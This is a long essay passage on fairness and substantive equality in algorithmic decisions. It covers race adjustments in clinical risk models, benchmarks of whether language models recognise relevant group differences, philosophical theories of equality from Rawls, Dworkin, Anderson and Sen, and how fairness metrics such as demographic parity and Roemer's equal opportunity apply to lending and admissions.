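Removing race from a model can also do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines predictions of colorectal cancer. Doctors ask about family history because having relatives with the disease raises a person's risk, but the answers are less complete for some groups. If a patient's parents rarely saw a doctor, "no family history" may only mean that the family's history is unknown.

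Zink and colleagues used data from a study that recruited patients in twelve southeastern states, mainly through community health centres. Their sample included 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 with no history of the cancer, 69% of them Black and the rest white. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% compared with 8.4%) and more likely not to know (7.2% compared with 4.4%), although a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer within ten years. In separate analyses of the two groups, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for white participants and made no difference for Black participants.

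They then built two prediction models from age, sex, family history, past screening and habits such as smoking. The second model also included race and let family history count differently for Black and white participants.

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of family history on the odds of cancer, white participants | × 1.26 | × 1.80 |
| Effect of family history on the odds of cancer, Black participants | × 1.26 | × 1.02 |
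| Ranking accuracy (AUC), white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Ranking accuracy (AUC), Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who develops cancer than to a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The gain in AUC for Black participants was tiny. The change in who counted as high-risk was much larger, and it matters more because high-risk patients are more likely to get screened. Without race, the model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk.

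It is less clear how much of this comes from correcting for bad records. Among participants who reported no family history, the second model also gave Black participants 1.38 times the odds of cancer that it gave white participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this partly to unequal access to care and screening, and to environmental factors. About 93% of the sample reported no family history, so this general adjustment probably changed the high-risk group more than the correction for family history. Their explanation about bad records did hold up in one check. When they treated "don't know" as a separate answer, which a model could do without using race, family history still predicted cancer better for white participants.

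The use of race in a formula is better judged by whether it makes the estimate more accurate for the people concerned, measured against an outcome one can trust, than by whether it brings a disadvantaged group more care, as it did in the cancer model, or delays care, as it did for kidneys. A cancer model that exaggerated Black patients' risk would send them for needless procedures. The cancer model here passes the accuracy test by a small margin. Zink and colleagues caution that other models may not, for instance if the target label is itself biased, and they would prefer better medical records to a permanent adjustment for poor ones.

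### Can language models tell when a group difference matters?

A hospital can remove a trait such as sex from its data by deleting a column. Removing it is harder with large language models, which generate text in reply to a written request, because the request often mentions someone's sex or religion. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether such models recognise when they should treat groups differently. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, half the questions call for treating two groups differently and half call for treating them equally. One question describes a shop that bans staff from wearing anything on their heads, and asks whether it may refuse to allow a baseball cap or a hijab at an interview. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religion.

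Wang and colleagues used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where equal treatment was right)

A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness. It would have done very well on most earlier tests, since 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed treat any difference between groups as bias. Two of the ten models they tested, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that they were not.

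Half of the question sets are about values, and a low score on those is harder to interpret. One question is whether more should be done to raise the representation of Black or white Americans among management analysts, and the answer scored as correct is "Black Americans". A defender of formal equality might know that Black Americans are underrepresented in the job and still answer "neither". Wang and colleagues accept that people may dispute these values, and suggest choosing the question sets that suit the purpose.

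Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, put the value questions to ten mostly newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna made the expected distinction in 77% of the cases about affirmative action that called for one, but in only 17% to 40% on the other three sets. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models were falling back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. When they made the models decide first whether group membership mattered, Luna's difference awareness rose on all four sets. However, Luna then decided that it mattered in 97% of the affirmative action questions, when only half called for a distinction, and its overall accuracy on that set fell from 60% to 52%. (The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, so they might do better in ordinary use.)

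Training can help a model judge when a question calls for a distinction between groups. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to do this and raised its accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Before training, the model answered yes to 89% of the questions, so its main fault was drawing distinctions where none were called for, and nearly all the improvement came on questions that called for equal treatment. At first, some of its explanations got worse as its answers improved. It learned that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic as director of religious education, but its explanation was that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A further round of training removed most explanations of this kind.

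Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained models to disregard race and sex only where they are irrelevant. They collected about 2,500 pairs of requests that differ only in the race or sex mentioned, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. Ordinary training had widened the gap in answer quality between groups. Their method narrowed it, and the models still adapted their answers where race or sex was relevant. But people had to write the policy for labelling the pairs, so the method relies on their judgment of when race or sex is relevant.

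### The costs of recording and of not recording

The Catholic example shows why many people distrust even justified distinctions. A doctor who sees race in a formula may conclude that race is a biological cause of disease, when race often stands in for poverty or poor access to care. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* contrasts this worry with the concern that leaving race out may make predictions less accurate and harm minority patients most.

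The categories are also crude. Zink and colleagues counted everyone who ticked "Black/African-American" as Black, but counted people as white only if they ticked no other category. The old kidney reports gave one figure for Black patients and another for everyone else, so a patient with one Black and one white parent could get either of two estimates, 16% apart, depending on which box the clinic ticked. A single box for disability would be even cruder, because a blind applicant and one with chronic pain need different things from an employer.

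Both objections apply mainly to using an attribute in decisions. An auditor who compares approval rates doesn't change how anyone treats a particular applicant. A few people in the wrong category will shift the average for a large group only slightly, though in a small group they can hide a real gap or create a false one.

Privacy is a concern at all three points because somebody has to hold the records. *Necessary for What?* (2026) suggests asking what each disclosure is for. It studied when language models that stand in for survey respondents need a person's demographic record. The record did little to improve estimates for the whole population, so the analyst could withhold it from the model. Comparisons between groups did require it, although even then the models made groups look more alike than they are. A lender could likewise give group records to its auditors but not to its loan officers.

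Some applicants will decline to state their race or disability, perhaps because they fear what the lender would do with the answer. If 20 of the group B applicants whom the example lender refuses leave the question blank, the auditor would see 32 approvals among 80 known group B applicants, or 40%. The measured gap with group A would then be 24 percentage points instead of 32. An audit can therefore understate a gap because it omits some of the people who were refused.

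Collecting no data on these traits is worse, because disparities between groups then can't be detected. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* found that family histories were less complete for some groups among 522,105 patients. It could do so only because the patients' records included sex, race and preferred language. Amsterdam missed Smart Check's growing bias against parents because it had not checked for it.

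## What does substantive equality demand?

An auditor with group records can see that fewer of B's applicants get loans and fewer of them repay. The records do not show what anyone should have done about the gap, or what B's applicants can claim now. Advocates of substantive equality agree that judging everybody by one standard leaves something out, but they disagree about what that is and therefore how to correct it.

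### Before the contest and after it

In the warrior society described earlier, anyone may compete for the warrior class in a test of strength, but the rich win because the poor are underfed. In *The Idea of Equality*, first published in 1962, Williams (2005) has the rich reply that they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is unfortunate that the poor are also weak.

Williams thinks most people would find this answer feeble, because everyone knows that poverty causes hunger and hunger causes weakness. The society could distribute its wealth differently. He concludes that a system falls short of equality of opportunity if some sections of society do disproportionately badly under it and suffer from a disadvantage that further reform could remove. This standard differs from demographic parity because it allows gaps that have no curable cause.

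Williams's real example was the eleven-plus, the exam that decided which British children went to grammar schools. Children from higher social classes did better, and Williams thought this was largely due to their surroundings. He argued that if Smith grew up in good conditions and Jones in bad but curable ones, we should treat Jones's conditions as something done to him rather than as part of who he is.

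According to Pomona College's *Williams on Equality* (2024), Robert Nozick objected that this only repeats the familiar claim that society ought to provide what people need. Nozick has a point, since the link between poverty and weakness does not show who must pay for the food. But the link does refute the claim, made by the rich in the story, that opportunities are already equal.

In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) call this the "before" problem of formal equality: people can use their privileges to build up qualifications before the contest starts. They add an "after" problem: winning one contest makes it easier to win the next. For example, a lender might see an applicant's bad credit record and charge an extortionate rate. The borrower then defaults, and the next lender sees an even worse record. The two problems can also reinforce each other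 across generations. In Williams's original story the winners come from wealthy families, but in Arif Khan and colleagues' retelling they are the children of warriors, whose parents' success gave them an advantage in the contest.

Formal equality can also hide where a gap came from. Suppose a bank gives its female staff smaller portfolios and slower promotions, then holds a fair competition for a senior post. Men win because they have better records. Anyone who looks only at the competition will attribute the result to qualifications and miss the earlier discrimination. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

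### How much luck should a society correct?

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argues that justice is mainly about the basic structure of society, meaning the major institutions that shape what people can expect from life. One of his principles, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from.

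Suppose 1,000 young people come of age in the warrior society each year, 200 of them rich and 800 poor, and compete for 50 places. At present nearly all 50 recruits are rich. If both classes had the same mix of talent and ambition, we would expect about 40 poor recruits and 10 rich ones under Rawls's principle. The society could keep its test of strength, but it would have to feed and school poor children properly before they take it and prevent large concentrations of wealth.

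Rawls admits that no society can fully achieve fair equality of opportunity as long as families exist, because even the willingness to make an effort depends on a happy home. The philosopher Paul Gomberg argues that equal opportunity for children of every class would mean abolishing the present division of labour.

Fair equality of opportunity also does nothing for people who are born weak. Rawls thinks natural talent should no more determine people's shares than class should, since nobody deserves either. He therefore adds the difference principle, which allows some people better prospects than others only as part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the worst off. Warriors could have larger rations if this improved the defence of the poorest villages, but not merely because they had won the contest.

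Luck egalitarians also start from the idea that nobody deserves their luck, but they give more weight to personal responsibility. Arneson (1999) describes their aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people suffer through no fault or choice of their own. Inequalities that result from voluntary choices may remain. On this view, the warrior society must feed the poor and compensate people born weak, but it may owe nothing to a strong person who ruined their health for a bet.

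The most detailed version is Dworkin's equality of resources, set out in his two-part 1981 essay *What Is Equality?* He imagines castaways who divide an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to bid. The division is equal only if it passes what Dworkin calls the envy test, which requires that no one prefer another person's bundle of resources to their own.

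An auction cannot deal fairly with differences in talent. If the castaways could bid for each other's labour, a gifted farmer would have to pay a fortune for the right to spend his own days writing poetry. Dworkin calls this the slavery of the talented. The political philosopher Matthew Clayton explains that Dworkin applies the envy test only to external resources and uses an imaginary insurance market to reduce inequalities in personal ones. For the warrior society, we would ask how much insurance people would buy against being born weak if everyone faced the same risk. Taxes would then replace premiums, and the weak would receive the payout.

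Gajane and Pechenizkiy accurately describe Dworkin's aim that people's shares may reflect their decisions but not their endowments. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) reports the same aim as making shares "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". But Dworkin's insurance scheme only narrows the gap between the weak and the strong, because few people would pay the premiums needed to guarantee themselves a champion's income. A computer scientist who tried to remove every effect of endowment would therefore go further than Dworkin does.

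Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objects that the insurance scheme discriminates among disabled people, because a cautious blind person who would have bought cover has a claim and a reckless one who would not has none. However, Dworkin asks how much cover the average person would buy, as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explains, so both would receive the same. Anderson also argues that people might not insure against very rare disabilities, though cover for a rare risk should be cheap. A more serious problem is that an average policy might not pay for what a disabled person needs.

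### Who decides what counts as a choice?

Dworkin distinguishes brute luck, such as being hit by a meteorite, from option luck, the outcome of a gamble someone could have declined. He concedes, as *Egalitarianism, option luck* notes, that the distinction may be a matter of degree and hard to apply, but he gives smokers who fall ill as a possible example of people who gambled and lost.

Anderson considers a soldier who started smoking in the army and later developed lung cancer. To decide whether he deserved treatment at public expense, officials would have to judge whether he should have resisted the pressure from his comrades, how much smoking helped him cope with combat, and how hard he tried to stop after the war. She thinks that this intrudes on people's lives, and that it also rewards those who can best present themselves as helpless. A lender that followed the same principle would need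 to find out whether an applicant's debts came from a layoff or an expensive holiday. (The economist John Roemer's formal model tries to avoid such inquiries by comparing people's effort only with that of others in similar circumstances.)

A strict line between choice and luck can also be harsh. Anderson points out that some luck egalitarians would not compensate people for the income they lose by choosing to give up paid work to care for children or sick relatives. Even a driver who negligently caused an accident should get medical care. Luck egalitarians can reply that some outcomes are so awful that nobody deserves them, however foolishly they acted. Anderson accepts this, but says it moves them towards her own view, since it means guaranteeing particular goods to everybody instead of making up for bad luck in general. I think the case of the carers is the stronger objection, because they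 have done nothing foolish.

### Equal shares or equal abilities?

Rawls measures how well off people are by their primary goods, which are all-purpose means, such as money, that any reasonable person would want. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, objected that this measure takes little account of how much people differ. Needs vary with health, climate, working conditions and body size, so the problem is not limited to a few hard cases. If the warrior society gave everyone the same ration, a labourer in the cold hills would still go hungry while a clerk in the valley had enough.

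Sen's alternative distinguishes functionings from capabilities. Functionings are what a person manages to do or be, such as being healthy, literate or able to move around. A capability is the freedom to achieve a functioning, given the person's abilities, resources and social arrangements. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first had the capability to eat well. In the London Review of Books, Williams contrasted Rawls's primary goods, which are means, with Sen's aim of equality in freedom itself.

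Gajane and Pechenizkiy describe Sen as proposing to compensate people for their unequal power to turn opportunities into things they can do or be. This is slightly off, because people convert resources, and the capability is the opportunity. The difference matters for lending because a loan is a resource, and two people with identical loans may have very different chances of running a business if one of them needs premises with a ramp and cannot find any.

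Anderson agrees with Sen that equality should concern capabilities, but points out that Sen leaves open which ones. Some people care about playing cards well and others about holidays in Tahiti, and society surely doesn't owe anyone either. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum answers with a list of central capabilities, while Sen prefers to leave the choice to public debate. Anderson argues that people can claim whatever capabilities they need to escape oppression and to take part in society as equal citizens. This requires strict equality in some capabilities, such as voting, but only a sufficient level of most. For example, everybody needs to be able to read, but not everybody needs a doctorate in literature.

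What counts as enough depends on the society. Sen often cites Adam Smith's observation that custom affects which goods people regard as necessities, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* notes. The capability approach therefore needs information about people's surroundings as well as about each person. Public goods require less information than individual payments do. A city can put ramps on its buildings without recording who uses a wheelchair, whereas a lender that decides one application at a time needs information about each applicant.

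### Compensation or standing?

Anderson's main complaint against luck egalitarians is that they insult the people they want to help. She imagines a State Equality Board that sends out compensation cheques with letters of explanation. The Board tells people without marketable talents that it regrets that others do not value the little they have to offer. It offers the ugly and awkward money as consolation, since nobody wants to marry them. She argues that keeping the letters secret would not help, because the reasons for the payments would still express pity. Unlike compassion, which responds to suffering, pity involves comparing someone with oneself and finding them inferior.

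Anderson thinks equality is about how people stand towards one another. Its aim is to end oppression, and people can claim resources because they are equals, not because they are inferior to others. On this view, the warrior society would still be unjust even if every child had the same chance of becoming a warrior, as long as those who failed had to live at the warriors' mercy. To be just, it would have to ensure that strength no longer determined who could speak in public, find work or refuse an order.

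The theories therefore reach different verdicts on the same people.

| Does this person have a claim? | Fair equality of opportunity | Luck egalitarianism | Relational equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented, but too poor to eat well | Yes, to a fair chance of growing strong | Yes, to the removal of the disadvantage or compensation for it | Yes, to enough food to live as an equal |
| Well fed, but born weak | No | Yes, to compensation | Yes, if weakness lowers their standing |
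| Strong, but crippled in a reckless bet | No | No, in the strict version | Yes, to care and a secure place in society |

(Rawls's difference principle could still help the second and third people if they were among the worst off.)

Luck egalitarians have a good reply to the charge of insult: compensation can express the judgment that a society that happens to reward strength has no right to leave weak people with less, without implying that their lives are worth less. Anderson's approach also requires some disclosure, since a person who needs a wheelchair to live as an equal still has to tell someone. Her objection is stronger against versions of luck egalitarianism that would compensate people for being ugly or dull than against those that would cover the extra costs of a disability.

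Relational equality also has gaps. Suppose two valleys have no contact, and one has much better soil. If everyone has enough and nobody dominates anybody, Anderson has little reason to object, although the people in the poorer valley did nothing to deserve less. Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* discusses people who could not live as social equals even with the best care, such as some people with terminal illnesses. It suggests that we should help them for humanitarian reasons unrelated to equality. That answer is sensible, but it implies that equal standing does not cover everything we owe each other.

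Williams saw this tension between opportunity and respect long before Anderson. He imagined a society in which surgeons could remove even genetic disadvantages, so that every child could compete on the same terms. He thought we would still object that such a society cared too much about success and treated children merely as locations of abilities. He wanted to keep both ideals, even though holding them together is uncomfortable.

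### Individuals or groups?

Legal theorists of substantive equality more often begin with groups than with the individual claims discussed so far. In her work on sexual harassment in the 1970s, the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that courts should ask whether a practice helps keep women in an inferior position because of their sex. She rejected the usual test of whether an employer treats women as it treats similar men, because that test makes men the standard. A pregnant woman, for example, has no man in an equivalent situation to compare herself with.

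In 2016 the legal scholar Sandra Fredman argued that no single principle captures substantive equality. She proposed four dimensions:

- redressing disadvantage
- addressing stigma, stereotyping, prejudice and violence
- enhancing voice and participation
- accommodating difference and achieving structural change

In the warrior society, these dimensions would mean feeding the poor, ending contempt for the weak, giving both a say in how the society is run, and asking why so much depends on physical strength. The dimensions can conflict. Amsterdam's welfare payments relieve poverty, but investigating claimants can add to the stigma. Claimants had a voice through the city's council of benefit recipients, but the city overruled the council on Smart Check.

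MacKinnon replied in the same journal that Fredman's list lacked the unifying idea of social hierarchy. In her view, stigma and exclusion matter because they are ways of keeping one group above another. Fredman answered that several dimensions are needed. Their disagreement is partly practical, since MacKinnon's test explains why a rule that burdens a dominant group differs from one that burdens a subordinate group, while Fredman's framework gives an official more to check.

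Critics can object that hierarchy is too vague to serve as a test. Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Dutch nationals are hardly a subordinate group in the Netherlands, but people who apply for welfare there may well be, and the test does not settle which comparison to make. A defender could answer that evidence on income, violence and political power often makes the ranking clear, and that formal equality relies on judgment as well, since someone has to decide which people are alike. This is a fair answer for cases such as racial segregation. It gives less guidance to a developer who has to choose between two models that each burden a different disadvantaged group. (Courts have nevertheless used versions of the idea.)

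A focus on groups can also overlook individual disadvantage. If a university favours applicants from a disadvantaged group, the places may go to its richest members, while a poor applicant from another group gets no help. Luck egalitarians can avoid this by looking at each person's circumstances, though this requires asking the intrusive questions that Anderson dislikes. Theorists of hierarchy can reply that wealth does not protect people from every insult or suspicion directed at their group.

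### The case for judging individuals

Critics sometimes underrate formal equality. Many people who accept that the warrior society is unjust would still want it to choose warriors by strength. Arif Khan and colleagues regard formal equality as real moral progress over hereditary privilege and suggest it as a baseline for machine learning. It can also be demanding. A college admissions test that overestimates students who can afford coaching and underestimates those who cannot breaks the rule that only relevant qualifications should count, even when nobody marking it knows who the students are.

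The moral appeal is respect for individuals. An applicant with a strong record can reasonably say that the lender should judge her by what she has done, not by what has happened to others in her group. But as *Relative notions of fairness* points out, no assessment can be completely individual, because every judgment about a person, including the lender's score, relies on generalisations from past cases. Respect for individuals therefore supports using accurate and detailed information more than it supports ignoring how someone came by their record.

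The same chapter describes Deborah Hellman's idea of compounding injustice. If someone has a poor record because of past discrimination, a decision maker who treats them worse because of that record adds to the original wrong. A lender could object that it did not cause the discrimination and should not have to pay for it. This objection has some force against making the lender bear the cost alone, but the borrower may still have a claim on someone.

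Rawls offers a way to keep both thoughts, since his principles apply primarily to institutions, not to each decision within them. The warrior society could keep testing strength, which matters to everyone the warriors protect, and also feed its poor children properly. But Arif Khan and colleagues observe that by the time a model makes its decision, it is too late to give people the opportunities they missed. Better meals for children would not help a 20-year-old who grew up hungry and is taking the test this year.

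## Can substantive equality be written into a model?

Only a correction in the selection itself can help that 20-year-old. If a model does the selecting, somebody has to write the correction as a formula, and most fairness measures that computer scientists use cannot serve as that formula.

### A test for inherited inequality

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure bias-preserving if a model that reproduced its target labels without error would always satisfy it, and bias-transforming otherwise. By "bias" they mean any systematic tendency to favour one group, whether or not it is unjust.

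With perfect foresight, the example lender would approve 60 people in group A and 30 in group B.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity metric (TPR) | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Equalized odds (TPR and FPR) | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% | Yes |
| Predictive parity (PPV) | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Demographic parity (approval rate) | 60% | 30% | No |

The first three measures are therefore bias-preserving. The lender would satisfy them whatever had caused the gap in repayment, including discrimination by employers.

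Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 measures from a 2018 survey and counted 13 as bias-preserving. Two of the 13, unawareness and a similar rule against direct discrimination, qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without using the sensitive attribute. The other seven measures include demographic parity, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness. (The list omits the preference-based conditions, but the test works for them too. A single error-free rule satisfies preferred treatment, as any single rule does. It would fail preferred impact against a benchmark of 48% approvals in each group, because B would get only 30 loans.)

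A model that predicts every label correctly satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, so choosing between them only affects how an imperfect model's errors are distributed between groups. People still have to decide whether the labels are worth reproducing, and Wachter and colleagues want them to do that first. Sometimes the labels are worth reproducing. If the 60 and the 30 were patients with a disease, for example, nobody would want a model that found equal numbers in each group.

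A bias-transforming measure need not promote substantive equality either, since demographic parity can be met by making the better-off group worse off instead of helping the disadvantaged one. Wachter and colleagues also warn that blindly enforcing parity in lending could bankrupt borrowers whose wages are too low to repay their loans.

Wachter and colleagues see a different risk in conditional demographic parity, a measure they have recommended elsewhere. It compares groups' approval rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary, and a developer could choose one that makes an unequal model look fair. Suppose that 80 of A's applicants and 40 of B's have secure jobs, and that the lender approves 80% of applicants with secure jobs and nobody else. Among applicants with the same job security, the two groups have equal approval rates, but the lender still approves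 64 people in A and 32 in B. Wachter and colleagues argue that if lenders publish the condition they use, regulators and applicants can at least dispute it.

Their main example is Ofqual's algorithm for A-level grades, described earlier. They describe a pupil, Jade, who hoped to study mathematics at Cambridge until the algorithm predicted a low grade for her. Citing press reports, they say the algorithm raised grades at small private schools and lowered them at large state schools, so poorer and ethnic minority pupils lost out more often. They ask whether the algorithm failed, since its designers built it to match past results.

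Suppose Ofqual had fixed the technical fault and predicted exactly what each pupil would have scored in the exam. The model would then have satisfied every bias-preserving measure, but pupils from badly funded schools would still have had worse grades on average. Ofqual would not necessarily have been right to raise their grades, because a grade is supposed to show what a pupil can do now, and a university that knows which school the pupil attended can allow for that itself.

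### Ranking people within their own group

Roemer's model offers a way to make such an allowance. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) adapted it for machine learning in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. The model separates a person's circumstances from their effort, which covers everything for which we may hold them accountable. People with the same circumstances form a type. Heidari and colleagues leave it to others to decide which features count as circumstances, and Roemer suggested that societies decide this democratically.

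Circumstances can also affect how much effort people make, since a child at a bad school may see little point in studying. Roemer argues that nobody is responsible for how effort is distributed across their type, so we should compare people by their rank within it. If F is the distribution of benefits, c and c′ are two types and π is a rank, equal opportunity requires that

F(benefit | c, π) = F(benefit | c′, π) for every rank π

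People with the same rank in different types must therefore have the same prospects. A lender might, for example, treat groups A and B as types and measure effort by credit score.

| Rank within the group | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | 640 | 540 |
| 60th percentile | 680 | 580 |
| 80th percentile | 720 | 620 |

An applicant from B who scores 620 is at the 80th percentile of her group. An applicant from A who scores 680 is only at the 60th percentile of his. An ordinary lender would prefer him, but under Roemer's model she ranks higher, because her percentile is the same as that of someone in A with a score of 720.

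If the lender approved everyone above the same percentile of their own group, it would approve the same share of each group. Roemer's model thus offers a justification for demographic parity, on the assumption that the whole difference between the groups' scores comes from circumstances. The justification fails to the extent that the difference has other causes.

Heidari and colleagues use the same framework to bring out the moral assumptions behind other parity measures.

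| Measure | Assumption about what people deserve |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone deserves the same |
| Equalized odds | People deserve what the target label records |
| Equal predictive values | People deserve what the model predicts |

Someone who justifies equalized odds this way must hold borrowers accountable for everything that affects repayment, including layoffs. Equal predictive values suit cases such as drink-driving, where the law punishes people for the risk they took, whether or not they caused an accident. On this view, the measures conflict because they rest on different moral assumptions, and usually at most one fits the case.

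### From ranks to a formula

Heidari and colleagues also proposed a measure of their own. Ideally, one would choose the model that did most for the worst-off type at every rank, but the best model for one rank is seldom the best for another. They therefore followed one of Roemer's compromises and chose the model h that maximises

min over groups z of ∫₀¹ v_z(π, h) dπ

where v_z(π, h) is the average benefit to members of group z at rank π. In words, average the benefit over all ranks in each group, find the group with the lowest average, and choose the model that makes this average as high as possible. Like a minimum rate constraint, this gives developers no reason to level down.

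However, averaging over all the ranks in a group gives the group's overall average, so the ranks no longer matter. Heidari and colleagues consider it convenient that their measure does not require anyone to specify effort, but this also means that the measure does not reward effort. Suppose group A receives the benefits in the first row, and a lender can choose between two policies for group B.

| | Lower-ranked half | Higher-ranked half | Average |
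|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Group B, first policy | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Group B, second policy | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The second policy gives the most to the people in B who made the least effort, but both policies score 5. Roemer also considered a version that finds the worse-off group at each rank before averaging. That version is closer to the original idea, and would score the first policy at 5 and the second at 2. Roemer had no strong preference between the versions, and Heidari and colleagues chose theirs because it is easier to compute.

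Heidari and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities. A method designed to equalise errors quickly closed the gaps between mostly white and mostly non-white areas, but it left the worse-off group with a much lower average benefit than Heidari and colleagues' method did. This is weak evidence, because they made up the formulas for benefit, as they acknowledge, and their method maximised the same quantity they used to compare the results.

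### Can a lender use Roemer's ranks?

Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstances. They imagine a talented child born into a family of acrobats. The family's trade is a lucky circumstance, but the child also has to practise. The family responds with more coaching, which encourages more practice. No formula could calculate how much of the child's eventual success is due to luck.

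They credit Roemer with avoiding this problem, since he only compares people within a type. But someone has to choose the types, and everything the types leave out counts as effort. If the only types are A and B, an applicant from B whose rich parents paid off her debts will rank high for "effort". A lender could define narrower types, for instance by adding parental income, but the ranks would become unreliable as each type included fewer people.

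They also object that we cannot use ranks to choose between the best apple and the best orange. If one loan is left and two applicants are both at the 80th percentile of their groups, the lender could treat them as tied and draw lots. This assumes that the same percentile reflects the same effort in both groups, which the lender cannot tell from ranks alone.

The most serious objection for lending is that banks need customers who will repay, even if others would have repaid with better luck. Lending to someone who is less likely to repay can also harm the borrower. Suppose that 60% of people who score 620 repay, compared with 75% of people who score 680. If repayment again adds 75 points and default removes 150, a loan would lower the first applicant's expected score by 15 points and raise the second's by about 19. Roemer's ranking would favour the first applicant, even though the loan would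 be expected to lower their score.

Arif Khan and colleagues recommend Roemer's method for university admissions. A university can teach a promising student what a bad school did not, and the university and the student share the cost. A bank, by contrast, does nothing to make a borrower's job more secure.

### Rewarding qualifications or building them

Arif Khan and colleagues suggest asking what a decision is for, instead of splitting each person's record into luck and effort. Their spectrum runs from decisions that reward the qualifications people already have to decisions that give people a chance to build qualifications for later competitions. They think most decisions should do some of both.

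| Decision | Suggested approach |
|---|---|
| A race to see who can outrun the king | Reward the fastest runner, whatever their background |
| A loan | Ignore irrelevant traits and check that the test is equally valid for every group |
| A televised singing contest | Judge voices without seeing the singers, but also favour those who would benefit from coaching |
| A programming job with training | Set a test of basic skills, then shortlist by lottery or for diversity among those who pass |
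| A university place | Rank applicants among people with similar circumstances |
| Any desirable position, where discrimination is entrenched | Use selection mainly to build qualifications |

The programming job is the most useful example because a minimum standard lets the employer hire people who can do the work without guessing which of them deserve their skills. It also avoids the false precision of ranking candidates who are all good enough.

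It is less obvious that loans belong so near the first end. Arif Khan and colleagues place them there because the bank's main concern is whether the applicant will repay. But a loan can also pay for training or start a business, and their own example of a borrower ruined by an extortionate interest rate shows how a lender can damage someone's later chances. A lender could use the employer's method by drawing lots among all applicants with at least a two-in-three chance of repaying. In the earlier example, a loan raises a borrower's expected score only above that level. The lottery would make credit available to some people whom a profit-seeking lender refuses. It would not help people below the minimum, and some applicants with excellent records would lose out to people with weaker ones.

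### After a refusal

Recourse means the steps a rejected person can take to get a better decision next time. A lender might tell an applicant to pay off a credit card. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) describes two students who apply to a programme for gifted pupils. Anne just misses the cutoff, while Dawn, who comes from a different background, is far below it. Both work hard and improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her second attempt, but Dawn fails again and again.

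A programme could admit equal shares of both students' groups and still treat Dawn's group this way, because demographic parity does not depend on how far below the cutoff the rejected applicants are. Bell and colleagues therefore measure how much effort successful reapplicants from each group had to make, and how long they took. (Dawn would not count, since she never succeeds, but they report the same findings when they include wasted effort.)

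They simulated 20 rounds of applications, with 100 places in each. As a remedy, they gave each group places in proportion to its size and filled them with its highest scorers. This applies Roemer's idea of comparing people only within their type. The table shows the average effort per successful reapplicant in the disadvantaged group, divided by the same figure for the advantaged group.

| Disadvantaged group | No correction | Selection within groups |
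|---|---|---|
| Starts far behind, tries equally hard | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| Starts far behind, tries twice as hard | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| Starts level, tries twice as hard | 1.06 | 1.37 |

In the first case, the remedy also reduced the extra waiting time from about 1.6 rounds to almost nothing. But when the disadvantaged group tried harder, the gap in effort grew, according to Bell and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the result as a smaller improvement. The gap probably grew because hard-working applicants now compete mainly with one another, so their effort raises the cutoff for their own group. Adding a second method, which retrains the model on examples of how rejected applicants could change, reduced the ratio in the second case to about 1.18.

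Bell and colleagues know of no public data on real recourse, and they doubt that the standard example, a bank advising a rejected borrower, happens outside research papers. American lenders do have to give reasons for refusing credit, but a reason can be as vague as having too many cards with high balances. The applicant does not learn how many cards to pay down, or by how much.

### Measuring more than approvals

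Nearly all these proposals count approvals, scores or places. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, thinks the field has paid too little attention to the choice of what to count. Any principle of distribution combines a measure, meaning what is distributed, with a rule for distributing it. "Equal predictive accuracy", for instance, combines accuracy with equality. Computer scientists have often treated unfairness as a problem of allocating resources, and Lundgard argues that in doing so they adopt a bias against disabled people that Sen and other capability theorists criticised in Rawls's theory.

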